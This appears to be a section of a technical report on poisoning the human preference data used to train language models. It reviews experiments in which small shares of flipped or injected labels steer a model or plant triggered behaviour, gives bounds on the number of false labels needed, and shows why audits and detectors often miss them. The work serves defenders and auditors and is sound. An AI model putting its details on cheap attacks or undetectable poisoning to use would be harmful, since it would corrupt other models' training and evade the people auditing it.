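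The language model then went through three rounds of training, in each of which it wrote 32 answers to every prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. Baumgärtner and colleagues called an attack successful if the share of wanted answers kept rising and reached at least 10% after the third round. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Ten of the twelve favourable attacks ended with the wanted mention in at least 95% of the answers. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five attacks they stayed at 3% or less.

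With one exception, attacks succeeded only when the reward model scored the attacker's answers above the originally preferred ones at least 82.8% of the time. The language model had a similar threshold, and every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already gave the attacker's answers more than 5.3% of the time. These figures come from 24 attacks on a single language model, so the exact values probably won't hold elsewhere, but the reason for a threshold seems general. A reward model can reinforce only answers that the language model writes, so training has little effect if the model rarely writes the attacker's answers. This may be why flipped preference labels alone had so little effect in the PPO experiment of Sanderson and colleagues.

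### Promoting a single answer

An attacker with a narrower aim may need far fewer false labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who can only flip labels and want the reward model to rank one outcome above or below others. They made the task difficult by promoting the outcome that a reward model trained on unpoisoned data scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

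In a language-model dataset of 30,000 pairs labelled for harmlessness, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough for attacks to succeed completely, whether they promoted or demoted their target. That is about 90 labels, which a single account could supply. The reward model's accuracy on other pairs hardly changed. Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only once because it needed so much computing. They also trained a language model on the poisoned reward model's scores, with the attack promoting a randomly chosen answer that the language model would otherwise have given less than 1% of the time. It gave that answer 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, 93.5% with 3%, and 99% with 5%.

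The same approach worked much less well on simulated robots. For one robot, success passed 60% with 5% of the labels flipped and reached about 90% with 10%. For two others, it was just over 50% even with 10% flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute the language dataset's vulnerability largely to the same prompts and answers recurring in many pairs, which lets an attacker find many comparisons that involve the target answer or one very like it.

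These results and those of Baumgärtner and colleagues have different implications for an auditor. If damage begins only above a threshold, an audit that finds half the false labels may prevent nearly all the damage. But in the experiment of Wu and colleagues, an audit that found four fifths of the false labels would reduce their share from 5% to 1%, and the language model would still give the attacker's answer 93% of the time. How much a partly successful audit helps therefore depends on the attacker's aim as well as on the number of labels removed.

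### Why repetitive data make attacks cheaper

Kusaka and colleagues ask for the smallest number of flips that would turn an honest dataset into one that produces a reward model of the attacker's choice. They assume that the reward model describes each answer by n fixed features and computes its score as a weighted sum of them. For pair i, let d(i) be the difference between the features of the two answers and p(i) the share of labels that favour the first answer. Training minimizes the loss from the Bradley-Terry model, and at the minimum the weights w satisfy

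Σ p(i) d(i) = Σ σ(w · d(i)) d(i).

The labels appear only on the left-hand side, which consists of n totals, one for each feature. Two sets of labels with the same totals therefore produce the same reward model, even if they differ on many pairs. In a reward model with a single feature, flipping 20 labels on pairs that differ by 0.5 changes the total by 10, and so does flipping 10 labels on pairs that differ by 1. Both attacks produce the same reward model, but the second needs half as many flips.

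The attacker's problem is to choose new label shares q(i) that

minimize Σ |q(i) − p(i)|, subject to Σ q(i) d(i) = the totals that the attacker needs and 0 ≤ q(i) ≤ 1.

This is a convex problem, and with this measure of effort it is a linear program, which standard software can solve. With N pairs, the attacker chooses N shares and has to satisfy only n equations. If N is much larger than n, many different sets of labels satisfy the equations, and the attacker can pick the one that takes the least effort. The data are then redundant, since many pairs carry overlapping information about the same few features, and this redundancy helps the attacker. A reward model with more features imposes more equations, so if the features are fixed, the attack takes at least as much effort.

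The same mathematics gives a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must change. For any successful attack, the bound is calculated from the part of the label changes that the features capture. It equals the sum of the squares of that part's entries, divided by its largest entry. In simulations, the smallest attack that Kusaka and colleagues found usually needed more changes than this bound, but the bound and a simple upper estimate differed only by a factor of three or four. Attacks could be made with fewer changes once the dataset had about five times as many pairs as the reward model had features.

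On real datasets, the number of flips needed fell modestly. Kusaka and colleagues started with an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a language model write longer answers, then removed unnecessary flips. They removed 8% to 13% of the flips, depending on the model, on a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, and 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 pairs. They could remove none on a dataset of fewer than 4,000 pairs, because the models had more features than training pairs.

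The largest reduction cut the attack on HH-RLHF from about 8,000 flips to 5,600, but answers then became only 27% longer on average, instead of 55%. These figures come from trimming one known attack, so they don't show how few flips would be enough for a real language model. Still, changing a general habit took thousands of flips and promoting one answer took about 90, which suggests that the number needed depends strongly on the goal.

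The theory also gives the attacker some unrealistic powers. The attacker knows the whole dataset and the features, and can set the share of labels on each pair to any value, though in practice most pairs have only one or a few labels. The theory further assumes that the defender trains to the exact minimum of the loss.

### A minimum number of flips for DPO

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives a simpler lower bound for DPO with a log-linear language model, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its fixed features. Each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, so the difference between two such vectors has length at most 2.

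Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights. At those weights the honest labels still push the model back towards what it would have learned from clean data. The strength and direction of this push are the gradient of the clean loss, written g. For training to stop where the attacker wants, the false labels have to cancel g. In a log-linear model, flipping one label always shifts the gradient by β times the difference in features, whatever the current weights are. No flip can therefore shift it by more than 2β, which gives

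number of flips ≥ length of g / (2β).

With β at 0.1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 0.2, so if g has length 2, the attacker needs at least 10 flips. An attacker who can tolerate a gradient error of size ε needs at least (length of g − ε) / (2β) flips.

Since the loss is a sum over pairs, adding more honest data of the same kind makes g proportionally longer. Apart from a small regularization term, the minimum number of flips therefore grows with the dataset, while the minimum share stays about the same. Lowering β is not a dependable way to increase the number of flips needed. Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller β weakens each flip, so more flips may be needed to cancel a fixed g, but g also contains a factor of β, which offsets most of the effect.

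Ten flips would be enough in the example only if each had the largest possible effect and all of them pushed in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues also prove a stricter condition, which uses B, the largest shift from any single flip, and μ, the largest cosine (ignoring its sign) between the shifts from two different flips. An attack with K flips and no tolerance for error is impossible if

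(length of g)² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1)).

With B at 0.2, the attacker in the example needs at least 28 flips if μ is 0.1, and at least 100 if the shifts are all at right angles to each other. More varied comparisons therefore raise the minimum number of flips, which is consistent with what Wu and colleagues observed about repeated answers and what Kusaka and colleagues observed about redundant features.

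All these figures are minimums. An attacker needs at least that many flips, but the attack may still be impossible, because there may be no set of labels whose shifts add up to the required change. The analysis again assumes that the attacker knows the dataset. The experiments used subsets of only 50 and 401 comparisons from a public dataset, and Yang and colleagues constructed the attacks so that a solution existed. The experiments therefore test the mathematics more than the danger to a large model.

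*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) examines how much damage a given number of flips can do. It considers any attack that flips at most K of N pairs, again with a log-linear model. Without a defence, the attack can change the average gradient by at most 2βK/N. The main defence removes the K pairs whose answers have the most different features, because flips there could do the most harm. The defender can find these pairs before training without knowing which labels are false.

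Removing the pairs also discards honest information. The simplest version of the guarantee adds the two effects, and the result is always larger than the worst case with no defence, so the guarantee alone doesn't justify removal. In the experiments, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the removed pairs.

### How many pairs an attacker has to inject

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds new pairs without changing the existing n pairs. The attacker knows the existing data and the training method, and can produce a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. The paper assumes that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features and, for DPO, that the language model is log-linear.

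For a reward model that scores single answers, they prove that the attacker can succeed with no more than about

(λ × L² + 2n × L) / 0.278

injected pairs, where L is the length of the weight vector that the attacker wants the reward model to learn, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If L is 1 and the dataset is large, this allows about seven injected pairs for every existing one. Baumgärtner and colleagues changed a language model's behaviour with injections of 1% to 5%. They had a looser goal than an exact set of weights, but the comparison suggests that the formula is a poor estimate of what a practical attack costs.

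Yang and colleagues, in their paper on attacks, cite this work as showing that the attacker needs a number of injected pairs that grows in proportion to the dataset. That reads too much into it. The proportional growth is in the upper bounds, which give a number of pairs that is enough. The lower bound, which Nika and colleagues prove only for DPO, is roughly

λ × D² / 0.278 − n,

where D is the distance between the starting weights and the attacker's, minus a tolerance. Here the existing data reduce the bound, because it has to hold even if those data already happen to favour the attacker's goal. With λ at 1 and D at 10, the bound is about 360 − n, so it rules out nothing for a dataset of 360 pairs or more. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes vacuous when the dataset is large or the attacker's goal is close to the starting model. A buyer of preference data therefore can't use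 this result to argue that a large dataset is safe from small injections.

Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes more resistant to poisoning, relative to RLHF with a reward model, the further the attacker wants to move the language model. Sanderson and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they tried to implant a triggered behaviour. Flipping 2% of the labels was enough with DPO, while flipping 5% had almost no effect through a reward model alone. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the theory concerns injections towards an exact set of weights rather than a triggered behaviour. But the experiment is the better guide for a defender choosing between the two methods, because the theory compares a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for RLHF and is not very informative when the dataset is large.

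The assumptions behind the lower bounds err in different directions. The bounds assume that the attacker knows all the data, so an annotator who sees only part of it needs at least as many false labels as they specify. The assumption of fixed features is less safe, because developers usually train the whole model, features included. Kusaka and colleagues show that the minimum number of false labels can then fall well below the minimum for fixed features, if the features can adapt in a way that suits the attacker. They consider this worst case too pessimistic for real training, but a defender who relies on the fixed-feature bound could still overestimate how many false labels an attack needs.

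## Choosing the targets and writing down the payoffs

Poisoning experiments measure how a given share of false labels affects a model trained on the whole dataset. A security game requires separate payoffs for each target, so the defender has to decide what counts as a target before estimating them. That decision also determines what the defender removes when an audit finds a problem, which can matter as much as how often the defender audits.

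### Four possible targets

The smallest target is a single answer pair. Its label is quick to check, and a defender can remove a false label without losing honest ones. But an attacker usually needs many false labels, and one label is weak evidence about whoever supplied it. Wu and colleagues argue that even someone screening labels by hand can't reliably tell a poisoned label from an unusual preference.

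If the target is an annotator account, the auditor can look for patterns across several hundred labels that no single label could reveal. Developers already remove data at this level. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a 2022 project in which Anthropic banned a few workers who were providing very poor data, though it didn't filter workers by how often they agreed with others. But accounts don't correspond neatly to people, since one attacker can run several accounts or pay several annotators.

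A batch is a convenient target because the contract lets the buyer refuse it. However, a strange batch may have an innocent cause, such as a rushed shift, which could look like coordinated poisoning. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can affect many annotators in the same way, so their labels contain less independent information than their number suggests. The defender can also group pairs by topic, which makes sense if the attacker cares about one product or one political question. But labels on a topic come from many accounts, so a bad result doesn't show which accounts to remove.

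The largest target is a whole data source, such as a vendor, a public dataset or the users of one product. There are few sources, so the defender can study each closely. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can approach the best possible error if fewer than half of its sources are corrupt, however the attacker alters their data. The learner has to keep the sources separate, because the guarantee doesn't hold if it trains on the merged data. The proof also assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution, which isn't true of vendors who recruit different people and use different prompts. With a small trusted dataset for comparison, the method in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) could learn even when more than half the data were corrupted or uninformative.

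A source is a crude target, though, because a good vendor may employ a few bad annotators, and dropping the vendor discards everyone else's work. Whichever target the defender chooses, it makes sense to record the source, batch and account of every label, since the defender can't recover that information after merging the data.

### Sixty false labels

Suppose an attacker submits 60 false labels and the defender's effective coverage of each is 5%, independently of the others. If the defender removes only the labels it catches, 60 × 0.95 = 57 survive on average.

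Now suppose the defender removes an entire account after catching one of its labels. If all 60 labels come from one account, the account survives only if every label escapes, which has a probability of 0.95^60, or about 5%. The average number of surviving labels falls to about three. If the attacker instead puts each label in a separate account, the average returns to 57. With the labels split equally among k accounts, the average is 60 × 0.95^(60/k).

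| Accounts | False labels in each | Average number surviving | Chance that at least 50 survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 6 | 10 | 35.9 | 23% |
| 12 | 5 | 46.4 | 47% |
| 60 | 1 | 57.0 | over 99.9% |

The chance that the audits catch nothing is about 5% in every row, because the number of false labels and the coverage don't change. Splitting the labels only reduces how much the defender removes after each catch.

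The audit should therefore include identity checks. If payment details or shared devices show that 60 accounts belong to one person, catching one account again removes all of that person's labels. Checks that make each account more expensive also help, since the attacker needs five extra accounts to get from 3 surviving labels to 36. Identity checks do much less against bribed annotators or malware on users' devices, both of which Wu and colleagues mention, because those accounts belong to different real people. To find colluders, the defender has to look for links between labels, such as the same unusual preference on the same topic. Such links can also implicate honest annotators who share an opinion.

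Konstantinov and colleagues prove a related limit. If each source supplies a fixed amount of data, adding more sources need not bring the learner closer to the best possible error, and only more data from each source will. For a buyer of labels, this suggests either hiring fewer annotators for longer, with some loss in variety of opinion, or holding back an account's labels until there are enough to judge.

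The 5% figure also depends on how the defender samples. If the defender inspects 5% of everybody's labels, each of the single account's 60 labels is a chance to catch it. Drawing 5% of the accounts and reading every label in them takes about the same work, but the single account escapes 95% of the time. And if all 60 labels share a fault that the reviewer doesn't recognize, the catches aren't independent and the account is more likely to escape than the calculation suggests.

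### Damage that depends on the whole set

The standard game that Kim and colleagues use fits poisoning badly because it assumes one attacked target and independent payoffs. Suppose damage begins only when 50 false labels remain. No single label does any harm, so a payoff table with one row per pair would contain only zeros and give the defender no reason to audit. Even without a threshold, Kusaka and colleagues show that different sets of flips can produce the same reward model, so a label has no fixed damage.

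Adding up separate payoffs can also lead the defender to protect the wrong targets. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) gives the example of a network with 20 nodes. Destroying node 1 or node 2 alone is worth 39 to the attacker, and destroying node 3 or node 4 alone is worth 75. If the payoffs added up, destroying nodes 1 and 2 together would be worth 78, and destroying nodes 3 and 4 together would be worth 150. A defender who could protect one of these pairs should then choose nodes 3 and 4 with probability 0.66.

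But nodes 1 and 2 form a bridge between two parts of the network, so destroying both is worth 238, while destroying nodes 3 and 4 is worth 142. The correct policy is almost the reverse of the additive one, and protects nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.63. An attacker who noticed the mistake could gain about 157 on average against the additive policy, compared with 89 against the correct one.

Wang, Liu and Shroff (2016), in *Non-additive Security Games*, let the payoff depend on the whole set of targets that the attacker corrupts. The difficulty is the number of payoffs, since n targets have 2^n possible sets. For 20 data sources that is about a million. Their solution separates what each target contributes alone from what comes only from the combination. For two targets, the interaction is

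B(1 and 2) − B(1) − B(2),

where B is the attacker's benefit. It is 160 for the two bridge nodes and −8 for nodes 3 and 4. If most interactions are zero, the defender has to specify only the others. Twenty sources with interactions between pairs but nothing larger need 210 numbers, and most of those may be zero.

Preference data probably have both positive and negative interactions. The two kinds of poison that Sanderson and colleagues combined in their PPO experiments had a large positive interaction. Two sources that promote the same brand would have a negative interaction if either alone was enough to make the model mention the brand nearly every time. *Additive Security Games* (2022) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to games with interactions, so a defender who includes them will find fewer existing methods to use.

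A simpler remedy is to choose larger targets, so that most of the interaction between labels happens within a single target. If 60 labels do harm only together and all come from one account, the account has a clear payoff even though the individual labels don't. This stops working when the attacker splits the labels across accounts. The defender can then assign a payoff to each whole plan, such as 60 labels through one account or 60 through twelve. The attacker again makes a single choice, but one audit can now affect several plans, so the defender can no longer treat each plan's coverage as a separate number.

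### Influence functions

To estimate the harm that particular labels cause, Kim and colleagues suggest influence functions. These estimate how a trained model would change if training gave one example slightly more or less weight, without actually retraining it. For a training label z, the influence on a chosen set of test comparisons is

influence(z) = −∇V · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on the label, V is the loss on the test comparisons, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The product −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) estimates how the parameters would move if z had more weight in training, and multiplying by ∇V gives the resulting change in test loss. A positive influence means the label makes the model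 worse on these comparisons. Deleting z from a set of N labels should change V by about −influence(z)/N.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this to reward models with 8 billion parameters. They reversed 6.6% of 15,000 labels to favour longer answers and, in a second dataset, 4.2% to favour flattering ones. A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unreversed one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, where guessing would give 50%. As few as 50 trusted test comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data, and the figure fell to 62% when they came from another dataset.

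The test comparisons also have to represent the harm the defender wants to detect. Min and colleagues used concise, helpful answers to find a bias towards length, and objective answers to find flattery. A defender therefore needs a different test set for each goal an attacker might have, and can't use influence scores to find a goal that no test set covers.

Influence estimates on large models have often been poor. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the training example with the most influence on a harmful answer was itself harmful. It was in more than 90% of cases when half the data were harmful, but in fewer than 8% when 8% of the data were harmful. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples worked almost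 every time. They give three reasons for the failure of influence estimates: H is too large to invert exactly, fine-tuning often stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test on small language models. They removed every sentence with a given property, such as a particular grammatical construction, from the training data and retrained the model to confirm that it no longer learned the corresponding skill. On average, influence functions did point to the removed sentences, but the best method's success varied greatly. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences, the share with the property was as high as 86% for one construction and only 30% for another. For facts it was at most 35%. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly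 relevant, but in an audit of preference data, such results could still put an annotator's honest labels under suspicion.

Scores for accounts, batches and sources add another error, because the usual method sums the influence of individual examples. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that these sums correlated well with the true effects of removing groups but could be far off in size. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, explain one cause. When many examples are similar, removing one changes little because the others remain, so the sum understates the effect of removing them all. Coordinated false labels are likely to be similar in this way. A correction for interactions between pairs of examples tracked the effects of retraining much better, though only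 in tests on small classifiers.

A sum can also hide effects that cancel. If 60 false labels in a batch each have an influence of +1 and 300 honest labels each have −0.2, the total is zero, as it would be for a batch of irrelevant labels, but removing only the false labels would help a great deal. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the variation in scores within the group as well as their sum, and found that greater variation tended to go with larger errors in the estimate.

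Influence functions seem useful for ranking targets and choosing which to inspect first, but the scores are too inaccurate to use as payoffs without checking them against retraining.

### Retraining, and the cost of losing honest labels

The direct way to measure what a group of labels contributes is to train the model again without it. Heo and colleagues define this effect as

f(model trained without the group) − f(model trained on everything),

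where f is the quantity that matters, such as the loss on test comparisons. With ten sources the defender needs eleven training runs, and more to average out the randomness of training. This is affordable for sources, expensive for accounts and impossible for every pair.

Retraining without a source measures only what that source contributes now. If the source is honest, the result is the loss from removing it, not the harm it could do if an attacker corrupted it. That harm goes in a different cell of the payoff table, and to estimate it the defender has to falsify a known share of the labels in a private copy of the data and train on that, as Fu and colleagues did with public datasets.

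A defender can easily underestimate how much is lost by deleting honest labels. Min and colleagues used influence scores to select 100 labels from Anthropic's original dataset as the most harmful, then asked people to judge them again. The reviewers found 47 wrong and 38 correct, and called the other 15 ties. In a random sample, only 13 were wrong, so the scores were informative, but a defender who deleted all 100 would have lost nearly as many correct labels as wrong ones.

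Removing accounts can change a dataset's majority verdicts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They regard much of this inconsistency as noise, so the change may be an improvement. But a defender who mistakenly removed honest dissenters could shift the reward model just as far, which would help the attacker.

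The one-catch rule makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose the defender inspects 50 of an honest annotator's 1,000 labels, and the reviewer wrongly rejects one honest label in a hundred. The account's chance of surviving is 0.99^50, or about 61%. It would be safer to inspect the account more closely after one catch, and to remove it only if the closer inspection finds more bad labels.

The standard game leaves out this burden of auditing because its payoffs depend only on what happens at the attacked target. The defender can add a penalty for each audit, equal to the reviewer's time plus the expected loss of honest labels when nothing is wrong. The total penalty is the sum of c(i) × k(i) over all targets, where k(i) is the penalty for auditing target i.

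### Who might attack

One plausible attacker type is a promoter, who wants the model to favour a product or a view, or to disparage a rival. Wu and colleagues give the examples of a firm that demotes a competitor's product and someone who suppresses information about vaccines. Most of a promoter's gain comes from a few topics in the dataset. Promoters who work as annotators see the pairs they label and perhaps those their colleagues label, but not the whole dataset or the model. They need the change to go unnoticed, since exposure would hurt the brand or cause.

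A saboteur wants to make the model worse, for example less truthful or more likely to help with harmful requests. The saboteur's gain roughly equals the defender's loss, so the defender can estimate one from the other. Ordinary tests may reveal a general decline in quality before release, in which case the defender loses the time and money needed to retrain the model. The loss is much greater if the harm appears only in response to a trigger that those tests don't include.

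The third type is a compromised supplier or platform, which can change labels after honest people have submitted them. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies training software that searches a customer's preference data for a chosen topic and flips the labels it finds. The customer in the experiment wanted to reduce hate speech. Flipping a quarter of the relevant labels lowered one reward model's accuracy only from 65.7% to 63.7%, and flipping all of them lowered it to 59.1%. A second model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.4%.

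Such a platform sees the whole dataset and may also run the training, so it comes close to the all-knowing attacker that the mathematical papers assume. Auditing accounts would punish annotators who did nothing wrong. The defender should treat the platform itself as a target and compare a random sample of the final training data with the annotators' original submissions. This check doesn't require judging which answer is better, so its detection rate should be close to 100%, provided the platform can't also alter the originals.

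The defender can treat these as separate attacker types, each with its own payoffs and estimated probability, because averaged payoffs would not match those of any real attacker.

### A payoff template

The defender fills in one copy of this table for each target i and each attacker type. The entries marked "audited" assume that the audit succeeds, and effective coverage accounts for audits that fail.

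| Entry | What it contains | How to estimate it | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(i, missed) | Harm from the false labels that stay in | Train on a copy with a known share of falsified labels | Change in behaviour measured, price of that change guessed |
| D(i, audited) | Honest labels lost with the false ones, plus relabelling | Retrain without i, and add the invoices | Mostly measured |
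| A(i, missed) | What the changed model is worth to the attacker, minus the cost of the attack | Expert range, guided by the measured change in behaviour | Guessed |
| A(i, audited) | Cost of the attack, lost pay and accounts, exposure | Contract terms and prices of accounts | Pay measured, the rest guessed |
| k(i) | Reviewer's time and honest labels lost when nothing is wrong | Audit labels already known to be honest | Measured |
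| Interaction with target j | Extra harm if the attacker corrupts both | Falsify both in one training run | Measured for a few pairs, otherwise assumed to be zero |
| Probability of the attacker type | How likely this attacker is | Expert range | Guessed |

Before using the numbers, the defender should check that D(i, audited) is larger than D(i, missed). In Lambert's example of a $500,000 contract over six weeks, an average weekly batch costs about $83,000. If the false labels in a batch would do $50,000 of harm and the buyer has to pay for the batch anyway, throwing the whole batch away is worse than missing the attack. The defender should relabel the suspicious part instead.

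The attacker's payoffs are the least reliable entries, but they don't have to be in dollars. Multiplying all of one attacker's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which target the attacker prefers under any audit policy. Experts therefore only have to judge relative gains, such as how many times as much a promoter would gain from corrupting one batch as from corrupting another. Asking several people separately for low, middle and high values is better than settling on one number in a meeting, because the spread in their answers shows which entries need an experiment.

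A wide range doesn't always produce a very different policy. In the earlier game with one reviewer and two batches, where a failed attack is worth nothing, the equilibrium audit probability for A is

gain from A / (gain from A + gain from B).

If experts agree only that A is worth between two and five times as much as B, that probability lies between 67% and 83%. If they can't agree which batch the attacker prefers, the probability could be on either side of 50%, and narrowing the estimate of the gain is much more useful.

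## What an audit catches

In the two-batch game, a reviewer who opens a corrupted batch always stops the attack. That assumption is often reasonable in security games, because a guard who finds a bomb in a suitcase knows what it is. But a reviewer who reads a false preference label learns only that someone preferred one answer to another, and an honest annotator might have had the same preference.

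Even honest labels don't always record a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite sixty years of research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, formed one on the spot from cues in the question, or understood the same question differently. These problems are common in judgements about values, where developers most need the labels. An annotator who contradicts an earlier answer may therefore be honest. Wu and colleagues add that people disagree so much that a reward model's accuracy could fall by more than 10% without making anyone doubt the data.

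A check on preference labels misses some false labels, which lowers its detection rate, and raises false alarms by flagging some honest ones.

### How well the available checks work

The most direct check is to have an expert judge the pair again. In the study by Min and colleagues, reviewers called 13% of randomly chosen labels wrong. Most of those labels were presumably sincere, so relabelling probably has a false-alarm rate of around 13%. Its detection rate depends on the attack. An expert can easily catch a reversed label when one answer is obviously better. An injected pair is harder to catch because the attacker's preferred answer may really be the better one, and the harm comes from what all the attacker's preferred answers have in common.

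A buyer can also mix in pairs where one answer is indisputably better, for example because the other gets a fact wrong. These known-answer questions catch careless annotators and people who reverse labels at random. They are much less useful against a promoter, who has no reason to lie about pairs unrelated to the product. Comparing several annotators' labels on the same pair can also check contested questions, but honest people disagree most on those, and colluding accounts can give matching labels.

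Outlier filters flag pairs that differ statistically from the rest. A spectral filter takes the model's internal representation of each pair, finds the direction in which the representations vary most, and removes the pairs that lie furthest along it. This works on image classifiers, where a planted trigger strongly affects the representation. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found no such separation between poisoned and clean pairs in language models, even when 5% of the preference data was poisoned and the backdoor worked.

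Wu and colleagues tested four defences against their label flips. Two, a spectral filter and Meta-Sift, remove anomalous pairs. A third trains a reward model, deletes the pairs with the highest loss and trains again. The fourth, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and corrects for it afterwards, which limits the effect of any single label. On the language-model dataset, with only 0.3% of the labels flipped, the attacks still succeeded almost every time against every defence tested, which excluded Meta-Sift because it needed too much computation. The high-loss filter failed even though it was given the number of flips and could delete one and a half times as many pairs. This is probably because flips promoting the same answer reinforce each other, so a model trained on them fits them well and gives them a low loss.

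ALIBI did better on product recommendations. With 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped on two of three simulated robots. These figures measure how often attacks succeeded, not how many false labels a filter found, so they can't be used as the detection rate in the game.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports how well two detectors find poisoned pairs in data on people's preferences between generated images. The detectors flag pairs with suspicious reward scores, using a threshold set on clean pairs. One detector rated a poisoned pair as more suspicious than a clean one 67% of the time. But at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, it caught only 4.5% of the poisoned ones, slightly fewer than flagging 5% of pairs at random would catch. The other detector caught 8.6%. A detector's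 average performance can therefore be a poor guide to how well it works at the strict thresholds an auditor would use.

The remaining check is a reward model trained on separate, trusted data, which flags any label that contradicts its scores. Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't test it as a detector, but their accuracy figures show roughly how it would perform. On the smaller of their two datasets, the clean reward model would have flagged about 48% of the injected pairs and 28% of the honest labels. On the larger, it would have flagged 39% and 27%. It would have flagged only 20% of the most common kind of injected pair in the larger dataset, a lower rate than for the honest labels.

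Baumgärtner and colleagues call detection ineffective against preference poisoning. They infer this from how closely the injected answers resembled answers people had preferred, in both wording and meaning. Ordinary accuracy tests also failed to detect their attacks. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) similarly reports that corrupted labels did not change the share of pairs ranked correctly, though they did change the distribution of reward margins, the differences in score between the chosen and rejected answers. To detect corruption from the margins, a defender needs several trained models or a dataset known to be clean.

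### Most flagged labels are honest

Because false labels are rare, even a good check can flag mostly honest ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are false, and a check flags 90% of the false labels and 28% of the honest ones. The 28% is the disagreement rate measured for a clean reward model, and the 90% is a deliberately generous assumption. The check flags 90 of the 100 false labels and 2,772 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 3% of the 2,862 flagged labels are false. Deleting every flagged label would remove more than a quarter of the dataset.

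| Check | False labels flagged | Honest labels flagged | Share of flagged labels that are false, if 1% of all labels are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical check above | 90% | 28% | 3.1% |
| Same, with relabelling's false-alarm rate | 90% | 13% | 6.5% |
| Clean reward model, smaller dataset (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | 48% | 28% | 1.7% |
| Clean reward model, larger dataset | 39% | 27% | 1.4% |
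| Image detector, looser threshold (*The Alignment Illusion*) | 8.6% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Image detector, stricter threshold | 3.0% | 1% | 2.9% |

A randomly picked label would be false 1% of the time, so the measured checks are only slightly better than no check.

A weak check can still help an expert choose which labels to read. An expert who catches 80% of the false labels they read would find 72 of the 100 by reading all 2,862 flagged labels, but only about 23 by reading the same number chosen at random. This gain depends on the generous assumption that the check flags 90% of the false labels, and on the expert and the check missing different labels. If the check flagged 48%, as the clean reward model does, the expert would find about 38.

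### How many labels it takes to suspect an annotator

Flags become more informative when an auditor counts them by account. An honest annotator's labels trigger the hypothetical check 28% of the time. If an annotator falsifies one label in ten, the rate is

0.9 × 28% + 0.1 × 90% = 34.2%,

an excess of 6.2 percentage points. Over n audited labels, chance alone gives an honest annotator's rate a standard deviation of √(0.28 × 0.72 / n), or 0.449/√n. The excess equals two standard deviations when

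n = (2 × 0.449 / 0.062)² ≈ 210.

After auditing 210 labels per annotator, the auditor expects about 59 flags for an honest annotator and 72 for the attacker. If the auditor accuses anyone whose count is at least two standard deviations above the honest average, they will miss about half of such attackers and wrongly accuse about 2.3% of honest annotators. Among 1,000 annotators, ten of them attackers, the auditor would accuse roughly five attackers and 23 honest people. Catching nine in ten attackers with the same threshold requires about 590 audited labels per annotator.

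Detecting an annotator who falsifies one label in twenty, rather than one in ten, takes four times as many audited labels, or about 840. A lower false-alarm rate greatly reduces the number needed. If honest annotators get 95% of known-answer questions right and the attacker lies on one in ten, 24 questions are enough to reach two standard deviations, but these questions cannot detect a promoter who answers them honestly.

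All these figures assume that honest annotators share one underlying flag rate. If an honest annotator with unusual tastes has a long-run rate of 34%, no amount of auditing will distinguish them from the attacker by this count. Such annotators probably exist, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency is systematic and directional.

Checking labels on the right topic is more effective than checking more labels. Suppose an attacker gives false labels only on one product, and all their labels on that product are false. If an auditor checks ten of those labels, the check flags at least eight 93% of the time, compared with about 0.1% of the time for an honest annotator. But the auditor has to guess the topic, and testing every annotator on 100 topics would raise the false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to about 9%.

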